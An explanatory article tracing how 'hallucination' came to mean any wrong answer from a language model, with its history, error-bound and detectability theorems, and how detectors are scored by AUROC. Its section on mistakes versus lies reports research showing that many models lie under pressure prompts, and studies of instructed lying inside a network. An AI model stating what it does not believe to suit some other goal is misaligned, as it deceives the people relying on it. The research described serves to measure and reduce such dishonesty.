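# Hallucination defined as a wrong answer, and hallucination detection as predicting errors

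## How "hallucination" came to mean a wrong answer

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that is false or unsupported by anything available to the system. The word is now used mostly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) gives its main current sense as "fabricated, unverifiable, or incorrect textual outputs". Researchers who need to count hallucinations often keep only "incorrect" and say that a model hallucinates when its answer to a question is wrong. Under that definition, a hallucination detector is a program that predicts whether an answer is wrong.

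The definition of hallucination as a wrong answer came later than several others. In 2000, some image researchers used the word for useful invented detail. Translation researchers in 2018 used it for a translation with no connection to the original sentence, and in work on summaries from 2020, a hallucination could be true. Other researchers today reserve the word for confident errors, unsupported claims, or particular kinds of mistake.

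One question brings out most of these differences. Suppose someone asks a language model, "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The winner was the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this question, with the novelist Haruki Murakami as the false answer, as a specimen of hallucination. A model might reply in any of these ways:

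- (A) "Haruki Murakami", stated flatly.
- (B) "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure."
- (C) "I don't know."
- (D) "Jon Fosse", reached by a lucky guess.
- (E) "Haruki Murakami", copied from a false document that came with the question.

Replies A, B and E contain the same wrong name. Reply C abstains, meaning it declines to answer. A reply expresses uncertainty if it abstains or if it answers with a warning that the answer may be wrong, as B does.

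### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the procedure with single letters in place of tokens and an alphabet of only four: h, e, l and o. In Karpathy's example a partly trained network reads "h" and gives each possible next letter a score: 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. A function called softmax turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

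$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, the letter o gets about 84% and e about 13%. If the training text is "hello", the correct next letter is e, so training adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the score of e and lower the others. In outline, a model learns spelling, grammar and facts by repeating this over a very large text.

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 0.5$ the share of o in the same example rises to about 98%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, while raising it gives more varied text and more mistakes. The two common ways to pick the next token are greedy generation, which always takes the most likely one, and sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. Researchers often use both. For example, *HACK* (2025), a study that sorts hallucinations by a model's knowledge and certainty, collects one greedy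 answer and five sampled ones at temperature 0.5 for each question.

Suppose a model answering the Nobel question assigns 60% probability to "Haruki" and 30% to "Jon". Greedy generation then yields Murakami every time, and sampling yields Fosse in roughly three runs out of ten. Reply D could be one of those runs, so although it is correct, it is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations, between the question and the probabilities, and some detectors use these instead of the answer's text.

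### Questions without documents

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Most earlier systems were given a passage that contained the answer or could search a collection of documents, like a student in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues took Google's T5 models, which have up to about 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained them further on questions with their answers. They then tested the models on questions alone, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. They point out that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

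To grade such answers, a benchmark stores one or more reference answers for each question. In the simplest procedure, a program puts the model's answer and the reference into lower case, strips articles and punctuation, and checks whether they match. This produces a correctness label, right or wrong, but the label is sometimes mistaken. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers that the program had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, and found that 93 were actually wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 were for questions where the benchmark did not list every correct answer, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. For example, one question asked where the US launches space shuttles from, and the stored answer was "florida". The program marked the model's answer, "kennedy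 lc39b", as wrong, although it is a launch pad in Florida.

Researchers now often have a second language model compare the output with the reference answer. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of how training data shapes what models can answer, checks whether the output contains the exact reference answer and also has a model judge the output using the reference answers. On the Nobel question, either method should mark A wrong and D right.

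### From sharper faces to an invented web address

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, date the word's first appearance in computing to a 2000 paper on images. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, found older uses. In 1982 John Tait wrote of a "hallucination of matches" in FRUMP, an early text-parsing program that found the content it was built to look for, regardless of what the text contained. Tait thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and report that, which amounts to preferring reply C to reply A. In 1985 Eric Mjolsness used the word in a thesis on fingerprints for a network meant to produce clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input.

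*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) also used the word for something useful. Surveillance cameras often record a face as a couple of hundred pixels, and the paper describes a program that enlarges such a picture from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. For each spot in the new picture, the program finds the training face that most resembles the input there and copies that face's fine detail as a prediction. It then solves for the sharp image that best fits both the prediction and the blurred original. According to the abstract, the "additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated". Eyes appeared in the output although the input held almost no evidence of them. On pictures without faces, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse than ordinary interpolation.

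In much of its later history, "hallucination" still meant detail that comes from learned expectation, with little basis in the input, but it was no longer a term of approval. Baker and Kanade compared their output with the original high-resolution photograph, so a good hallucination was an accurate one. Ji and colleagues note that researchers on image captioning and object detection later came to use the word for objects that a system reports but that are not in the image.

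Karpathy brought the word to text generated by neural networks in a 2015 post. One of the networks in the post was trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia and produced imitation articles with headings and links. One link led to a Yahoo address that did not exist, and Karpathy remarked with amusement that "the model just hallucinated it". Falsity was now part of the word's meaning, since Karpathy called the address a hallucination because it did not exist. But the network's task was to produce text that looked like Wikipedia, not to answer questions, so inventing a link was not a failure at that task.

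### Translation and summaries

Three years later, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for a fault, namely translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example in which a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks was translated into an English sentence beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

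The 2018 work also introduced a test that needs no human judge. In the version that Raunak and colleagues ran, a program first checks that the model translates a sentence tolerably, then adds one common word to the beginning and has the model translate it again. If the two translations share almost no wording, this counts as a hallucination. Hallucinations were rare for ordinary sentences. Raunak and colleagues made three comparisons, each trying 30 inserted words. In the one with the largest difference, 51 of the 100 training sentences that the model had memorised most strongly produced a hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 sentences picked at random.

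Translation thus added a source text to compare the output with, and only severe errors counted as hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues put hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults and list mistranslated names as a separate, more ordinary problem. By that standard, reply A, which is on topic but has one wrong name, would hardly qualify as a hallucination.

Research on summarisation still defined hallucination relative to a source text, but more broadly. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that it does not contain. Their example is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, in which Sadiq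 Khan appears as the likely rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another changed the candidate's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic one. A third correctly dated the election to 2016, but this is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not give the year.

Annotators examined five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the journalists' own, because reporters add background that the article leaves out. Intrinsic hallucinations were more common in the systems' summaries, at 17% to 20%, than in the journalists', at 7%. When annotators checked the systems' extrinsic hallucinations against Wikipedia and web searches, over 90% were false. Maynez and colleagues left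 the journalists' summaries out of this check because they presumed them to be factual. Treating unsupported claims as false was therefore reasonable for the systems of 2020, but not for a well-informed writer.

Maynez and colleagues distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source text the model received, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. The field still uses both terms. The date 2016 was factual but unfaithful, while Reply E is faithful to its document but false.

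### When the world becomes the source

The survey by Ji and colleagues combined these uses by defining hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided ...". They treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, and they defined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations a little differently from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

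Question answering did not fit well, and Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for it. They observed that the literature dealt mainly with intrinsic hallucination "where the source is the world knowledge". Nearly all of it used human ratings of the factual correctness of answers, which they said could serve as a measure of hallucination. The systems they had in mind still mostly searched for documents before answering, and their own examples compare answers with Wikipedia pages. In one example, a system described the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes, but according to Wikipedia it is an index of 30 companies.

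In the closed-book setting, the model lacks even those documents. If an intrinsic hallucination is a contradiction of the source, and the source is everything true about the world, then an intrinsic hallucination is a false statement. If a benchmark then represents the truth about each question by a stored reference answer, a false statement becomes an answer that doesn't match the reference. Neither step is strange on its own, but together they change the meaning of "hallucination" from an unfaithful output to a wrong answer.

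The change eliminates the extrinsic type, because no true statement can lack support in the set of all true statements. The year 2016 was an extrinsic hallucination in a summary, but it is a correct answer to the question of when the election took place. Reply D also counts as correct now, however the model arrived at "Jon Fosse."

Liu and colleagues state the general case formally. Let $C(y)$ be the set of claims in an output $y$, given in response to an input $x$. Let $W$ be a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and let $P$ be a policy that settles which source wins when sources conflict. A truth function $T_{W,P}$ marks each claim true, false or unknown, and $y$ hallucinates if and only if

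$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

Checking an answer against a stored reference is the special case in which the world never changes and the truth function only looks the answer up in a list. Whether reply E is a hallucination depends on $P$. It is not one if the supplied document overrides outside facts, as it does in summarisation, but it is one if real-world facts override the document. Depending on this choice, even a true answer can count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They suggest that a researcher on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on question answering might not.

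The word was already used in closed-book question answering before the survey appeared, but in a narrower sense. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". In this sense, a hallucination is a plausible answer that the model invents when it lacks the knowledge, so repeating a falsehood learned from its training text would be a different kind of error. Roberts and colleagues did not try to measure hallucination, and correctness labels could not have measured it because they record neither how plausible an answer is nor how unsure the model was.

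The broad sense spread with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Confidently Nonsensical?*, a survey of the research literature, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) credit the launch with popularizing the term, which by then meant inaccuracies and factual mistakes. By 2025, some papers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. In the closed-book setting of *HACK*, any answer that does not exactly match the reference is a hallucination. Taken literally, that rule makes reply C a hallucination because it does not match "Jon Fosse", even though it makes no false statement about the prize.

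## The view that every wrong answer is a hallucination

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" even more broadly than *HACK* does. It defines hallucinations as "any type of error generated by an LLM" (a large language model), including factual inaccuracies, biases and failures of common sense. Its ten datasets include more than trivia questions. One asks the model to label film reviews as positive or negative, so a model that labels a hostile review as positive has hallucinated under this definition. Another, WinoBias, tests whether the model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype.

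Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, define hallucination somewhat more narrowly, as "false information that a language model outputs". The text is their record of a lecture that Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, gave at MIT in March 2026. In it, hallucinations are one kind of error, distinct from spelling and grammar mistakes. On a factual question, though, a wrong answer is a hallucination under both definitions, however the model came to produce it.

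### Why count every error

In an example from the lecture notes, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked what "PGGB" stands for and suggested "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". The first is a real company with different initials, while the second doesn't exist. Anyone reserving "hallucination" for inventions would have to decide whether the first answer was invented or just a mix-up, which might depend on what the model had read in training. But anyone who knows that the letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain can tell that both answers are wrong.

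Orgad and colleagues give a similar reason for their choice. They wanted a definition they could apply without access to the training data, which rules out defining a hallucination as an inconsistency with that data. They also object that many existing classifications are "human-centric", meaning that they sort errors by how people perceive them. Two errors that look alike to a reader could have different origins inside the network, so they start with all errors and look for differences among them in the model's internal activations.

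The definition also fits what the person asking cares about. Horokh and Rizzo mention models making up court cases. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist is in the same trouble whether the model invented it or copied it from an unreliable web page. A company deciding whether to put a model in front of customers needs to know how often it will be wrong, and a count that left out some wrong answers because of where they came from would be too low.

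A third, theoretical advantage is that researchers can prove results about all errors as a single set without first deciding what distinguishes some of them from the rest.

### A lower bound on errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves a result of this kind about pretraining, the initial stage of training on next-token prediction. The paper splits a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Let $p$ be the distribution that the training text comes from. The paper assumes that this text is free of errors, so $p(E) = 0$. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution of texts that the trained model generates. The model's error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, the chance that a generated text is an error.

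The theorem compares generating text with a classification task called "is it valid?". Half of the test texts come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: it labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test texts that this classifier gets wrong. Then

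$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between how often the model generates texts in $T$ and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

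Consider a person whose birthday was missing from the training text, and suppose that the only plausible texts are the 365 possible dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is right about all the wrong dates and wrong about the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$, which is no better than tossing a coin. No date is above the threshold, so $T$ is empty and $\delta = 0$. The theorem then gives

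$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \;\approx\; 0.997.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is very slightly higher. The article's 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports a real case in which an open-source model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

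The proof handles texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ under the model but only $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If these have a total probability of $q$ under $p$, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must generate texts below the threshold with a probability within $\delta$ of $q$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must come from errors.

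The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the texts in $T$ by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities so they still add up to 1. When the factor is 1, the loss changes with the factor at a rate equal in size to $\delta$. So if $\delta$ is not zero, changing the factor slightly would lower the loss, and training should make that change.

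A model can still avoid errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, so a model that always says it has an error rate of zero. If the training text nearly always states a date, such a model has a $\delta$ close to 1, and the bound falls to about zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. A badly calibrated model can also do much worse than the bound. One that always answers "21 August" to our birthday question has a $\delta$ of 1 and a lower bound of zero, but it is wrong unless the person was born on that day.

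A further theorem estimates how many such gaps a model will have. In an idealised setting where each question has one arbitrary answer, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once so far to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The share of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many facts are missing altogether, and the model can only guess at those. The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times. It doesn't explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles, which people usually mention more than once.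 Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such titles.

### Whether a detector can exist

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could detect a model's hallucinations even in principle. They, too, equate hallucination with falsehood. Let $K$ be the set of all true statements and $G$ the set of everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

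The detector isn't given $K$, but it is given a list of candidates $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, each the set of true statements in some possible world. Karbasi and colleagues call these sets "languages", after an older theory about learning a language from example sentences. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every member of $K$ eventually appears. It may also check whether particular statements are in $G$. After each true statement, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

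Their illustration uses numbers in place of statements, with $L_i$ containing all the multiples of $i$. If the truth is the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, since 3 is not even.

The main theorem is that a successful detector exists for a list of languages if and only if some method can identify the true language $K$ from the same examples. A program that has identified $K$ can detect hallucinations by checking the model's outputs against it. To prove the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues run the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. Candidates that lack an observed true statement are ruled out, and the detector eventually flags those that contain all the true statements plus some false ones. The first candidate to survive both tests is $K$. The computer scientist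 Dana Angluin's work from 1980 implies that identification from true examples, and therefore detection, is impossible for most lists.

A small case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the truth is either all the whole numbers or only those from 1 up to some unknown limit, and the model outputs every whole number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again. The truth might be just 1, so the detector must at some point announce a hallucination. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector announces one again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the detector sees every whole number. The truth in that case is all the whole numbers and the model never hallucinated, but the detector keeps raising false alarms. (Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for the multiples either. This is a slip, because the smallest number shown eventually reveals which language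 is the true one, but it doesn't affect the theorem.)

True examples alone can't show that a statement is false, so adding labelled false examples changes the result completely. Suppose the detector sees every possible statement, each marked true or false. It can announce a hallucination once it sees a statement marked false that the model can output. If the model never hallucinates, the detector never announces one. If it does, one of its false statements will eventually turn up. In the case above, if the true statements stop at 2, the detector eventually sees 3 marked false, and the model outputs 3. This rule works for every countable list of languages.

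This is a good argument for training detectors on wrong answers as well as right ones, which correctness labels make possible. But the theorem assumes that the labels are perfect and that every statement is true or false, and it sets no limit on how many examples the detector may need. It also covers only whether the model as a whole hallucinates, and for any current model the answer would surely be yes. It gives no guarantee about judging single answers to questions that nobody has labelled yet, which is what a practical detector has to do.

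### What the theorems leave open

The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't use the fact that the texts in $E$ are false, so it applies to any kind of fault. Besides wrong birthdays, the article's examples of errors include the misspelt greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" and the miscount "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". Another example concerns trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same text with "He", such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't reliably choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model must be wrong at least half of the time.

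The theorem covers misspellings, miscounts and invented birthdays equally, but that is no reason to call them all hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues don't suggest it is. They write that they "side-step these definitional tangles" by analysing an abstract set of errors, and the preprint calls hallucinations "an important special case" of errors. The *Nature* article opens with "confident, plausible falsehoods", a narrower description than the one in Kalai's lecture. The theorem is compatible with both descriptions, since anyone who prefers a narrower definition can pick a smaller $E$.

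This flexibility is limited because $E$ is a set of texts. The theorem can accommodate a definition that depends on wording, such as one that counts only unhedged falsehoods, but not one that depends on what the model knew. Under that kind of definition, the same text could be an error on one occasion and valid on another.

After proving its bound, the article also separates the causes of errors. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Models miscount letters because they receive words as tokens rather than letters. More training text containing birthdays should help with the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

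### Mistakes, old facts and lies

People normally distinguish a mistake from a lie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal study of honesty, gives the example of a referee who makes a false call because he wrongly believes there was a bribe. The referee is honest but not truthful, and a correctness label records only that his call was false.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates lying from inaccuracy. They define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from one's belief $B$, with the intent that the listener accept $S$ as true. Inaccuracy is a belief $B$ that is false. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when the prompt gives it no reason to lie. To find this answer, they ask a neutral question three times, and they add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. They then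 give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some other purpose. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The benchmark doesn't check intent separately, because the situations are designed so that a false statement would mislead someone.

Applied to the Nobel question, the comparison gives four cases:

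| Answer to the neutral question | Answer under pressure | Correctness label for the answer under pressure | Classification in MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fosse | Fosse | Right | Accurate and honest |
| Murakami | Murakami | Wrong | Inaccurate but honest |
| Fosse | Murakami | Wrong | Accurate but lying |
| Murakami | Fosse | Right | Inaccurate and lying |

The two middle rows get the same correctness label, although one is an honest mistake and the other is a lie. The label also misses the lie in the last row, because the statement happens to be true.

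Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Most of the models lied in more than a third of cases. The rate was 63% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Someone who counted only wrong answers to neutral questions would have seen steady improvement and missed the lying. As a check, Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases.

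Later results have complicated the trend but not the distinction. In October 2026, honesty scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, ranged from about 42% to 96%. These scores are somewhat generous because they count evasive replies and cases without a clear belief, together roughly 25% to 35% of replies, as not lying. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication with seven newer models, reports that greater computing power still goes with greater accuracy. Most of the newer models also fit the old pattern on honesty, but two of the most accurate are much more honest than it predicts.

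Other researchers have had to draw the same line. In the rubric of *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception, a wrong answer caused by a misreading or a miscalculation is not deception unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, use the formulas

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent}).$$

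Both formulas measure the chance of a wrong answer and differ only in the circumstances, but the difference inside the network was considerable. Huan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions it usually answered correctly but almost always got wrong when told to lie. They then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, and its error rate when told to lie fell to about its ordinary rate. This removed the lies but not the ordinary mistakes, so a developer who wants to reduce wrong answers would need to know which of the two they are.

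Outdated answers are another case. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 3,511 questions about positions and ownership that change over time, such as who coaches a football club. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. For another club, it named someone who was not on the recorded list of coaches. Elbadry and colleagues call this second error a confabulation, though they note that an incomplete list could also produce it.

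A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, called a probe, can tell these two kinds of wrong answer apart. Across six models, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A related task was to spot questions whose answers had changed since the model's training ended. A probe trained for that task scored 0.80 to 0.93, while methods built to detect errors or uncertainty scored only 0.49 to 0.56. Those methods weren't designed for this task, so their low scores don't show that they fail to predict errors. The results do show that the activations contain a distinction that is lost when answers are labeled only as right or wrong.

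Benchmarks also go out of date, which weakens the claim that the broad definition is easy to check. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were outdated. One benchmark still had China as the most populous country, so it would have marked the correct answer, "India", wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost marks in this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate because the program that looked up current answers was right in about 90% of the cases people checked. The definition itself isn't at fault, since "India" is true, but a researcher who applies it with an old answer key will count true answers as hallucinations.

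### How defenders can reply

A defender can answer that researchers can count errors first and sort them afterwards. Orgad and colleagues do this themselves, sorting errors by how the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Elbadry and colleagues show that such sorting can work, but they needed a dated history of each fact, which a list of right and wrong marks does not contain. The defender's answer therefore holds only if researchers keep that extra information.

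Lies are also a smaller problem for ordinary benchmarks than one might infer from MASK. A trivia question gives a model no obvious reason to lie, so most wrong answers there are presumably mistakes. Huan and colleagues rely on this when they treat every wrong answer to a simple factual question as a hallucination. I expect the assumption to fail where a model has another goal, such as selling a product. A hallucination rate measured on trivia would then be a poor measure of how often the model misleads people.

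Defenders can add that it is unclear whether language models have beliefs at all, and that a definition based on wrong answers avoids the question. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use consistent answers as a working substitute for beliefs. The wrong-answer definition is a sound basis for counting failures, but it leaves out information needed to explain them or choose a remedy.

### The five Nobel replies

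On this view, reply A, which flatly answers "Haruki Murakami", is a hallucination. So is reply E, which takes the same name from a false document, because the definition doesn't depend on where an error came from. Reply D, the lucky guess "Jon Fosse", is not a hallucination because it is correct.

B, "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure", is a hallucination if the grader looks only at the name. That label is harder to defend on the grounds that the answer misleads the user, because "I am not sure" gives the user a reason to check. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises correctness checks for treating highly confident errors like appropriately uncertain ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that their division of replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that evaluations should handle phrases such as "I would guess".

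Defenders of the view disagree about whether C, "I don't know", is a hallucination. Kalai counts it as valid because it contains no false information. Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals from their data, saying that refusals are easy to classify as incorrect. If an incorrect reply is an error and every error is a hallucination, C would be a hallucination too, as it is under the exact-match rule in *HACK*.

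## How hallucination detection becomes a prediction of correctness

If a hallucination is simply a wrong answer, a list of quiz questions is enough to test a hallucination detector. Orgad and colleagues set out the usual experiment formally:

1. Collect questions $q_i$ and their reference answers $y_i$.
2. Have the model answer each question, which gives $\hat y_i$.
3. Compare $\hat y_i$ with $y_i$ and record a correctness label $z_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
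4. Run the detector, which scores each answer without access to $y_i$.
5. Measure how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones, usually with AUROC.

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, treat any factually incorrect answer as a hallucination. In one of their examples, the model Falcon-7B completed the phrase "Tsar Peter I was born in" with the year 1984 and a degree from a Croatian university. Their program counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, so it accepts "Berlin, which is also its most populous city" as the capital of Germany. Some other automatic labels are stricter and, according to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), penalise a correct answer for adding a true detail that the reference lacks.

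Renaming the label in this experiment from "hallucination" to "error" would not affect any score or AUROC, and researchers ran the experiment with the label "error" long before ChatGPT. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the probability that a neural network classifier assigned to its predicted class to detect the inputs it had misclassified. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty also began as a way to detect incorrect outputs.

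In one case the old name and the new one cover the same quantity. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that a model's sampled answer to a question is correct. Their abstract doesn't mention hallucination. Four years later, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained a probe to predict "hallucination risk", defined as

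$$p^* = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is incorrect}],$$

where $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hallucination risk is therefore just $1 - \text{P(IK)}$.

### Working out AUROC

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three wrong. A detector gives the wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the right answers 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

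The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To use a detector, we pick a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.55, our detector catches two of the three wrong answers and flags no right ones. Lowering it to 0.45 adds only a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.3 catches the last wrong answer. If we plot the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged, we get a staircase. The area under it is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac56$, the same as before.

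AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide all five scores by 100, AUROC stays at 0.83, even though the highest score falls from 0.9 to 0.009. As Kadavath and colleagues note, AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that answers with a score of 0.9 are wrong 90% of the time.

It also ignores how common errors are. Take a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones, and run it on 1,000 answers:

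| | 50% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80% | 17% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, and the detector catches a share $d$ of these and flags a share $f$ of the right ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

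The AUROC can be the same in both columns because it compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore also reports the share of outputs flagged minus the share that are hallucinations. This difference is zero in the first column. In the second, it is 18 percentage points, because the detector flags 23% of the answers when only 5% are wrong.

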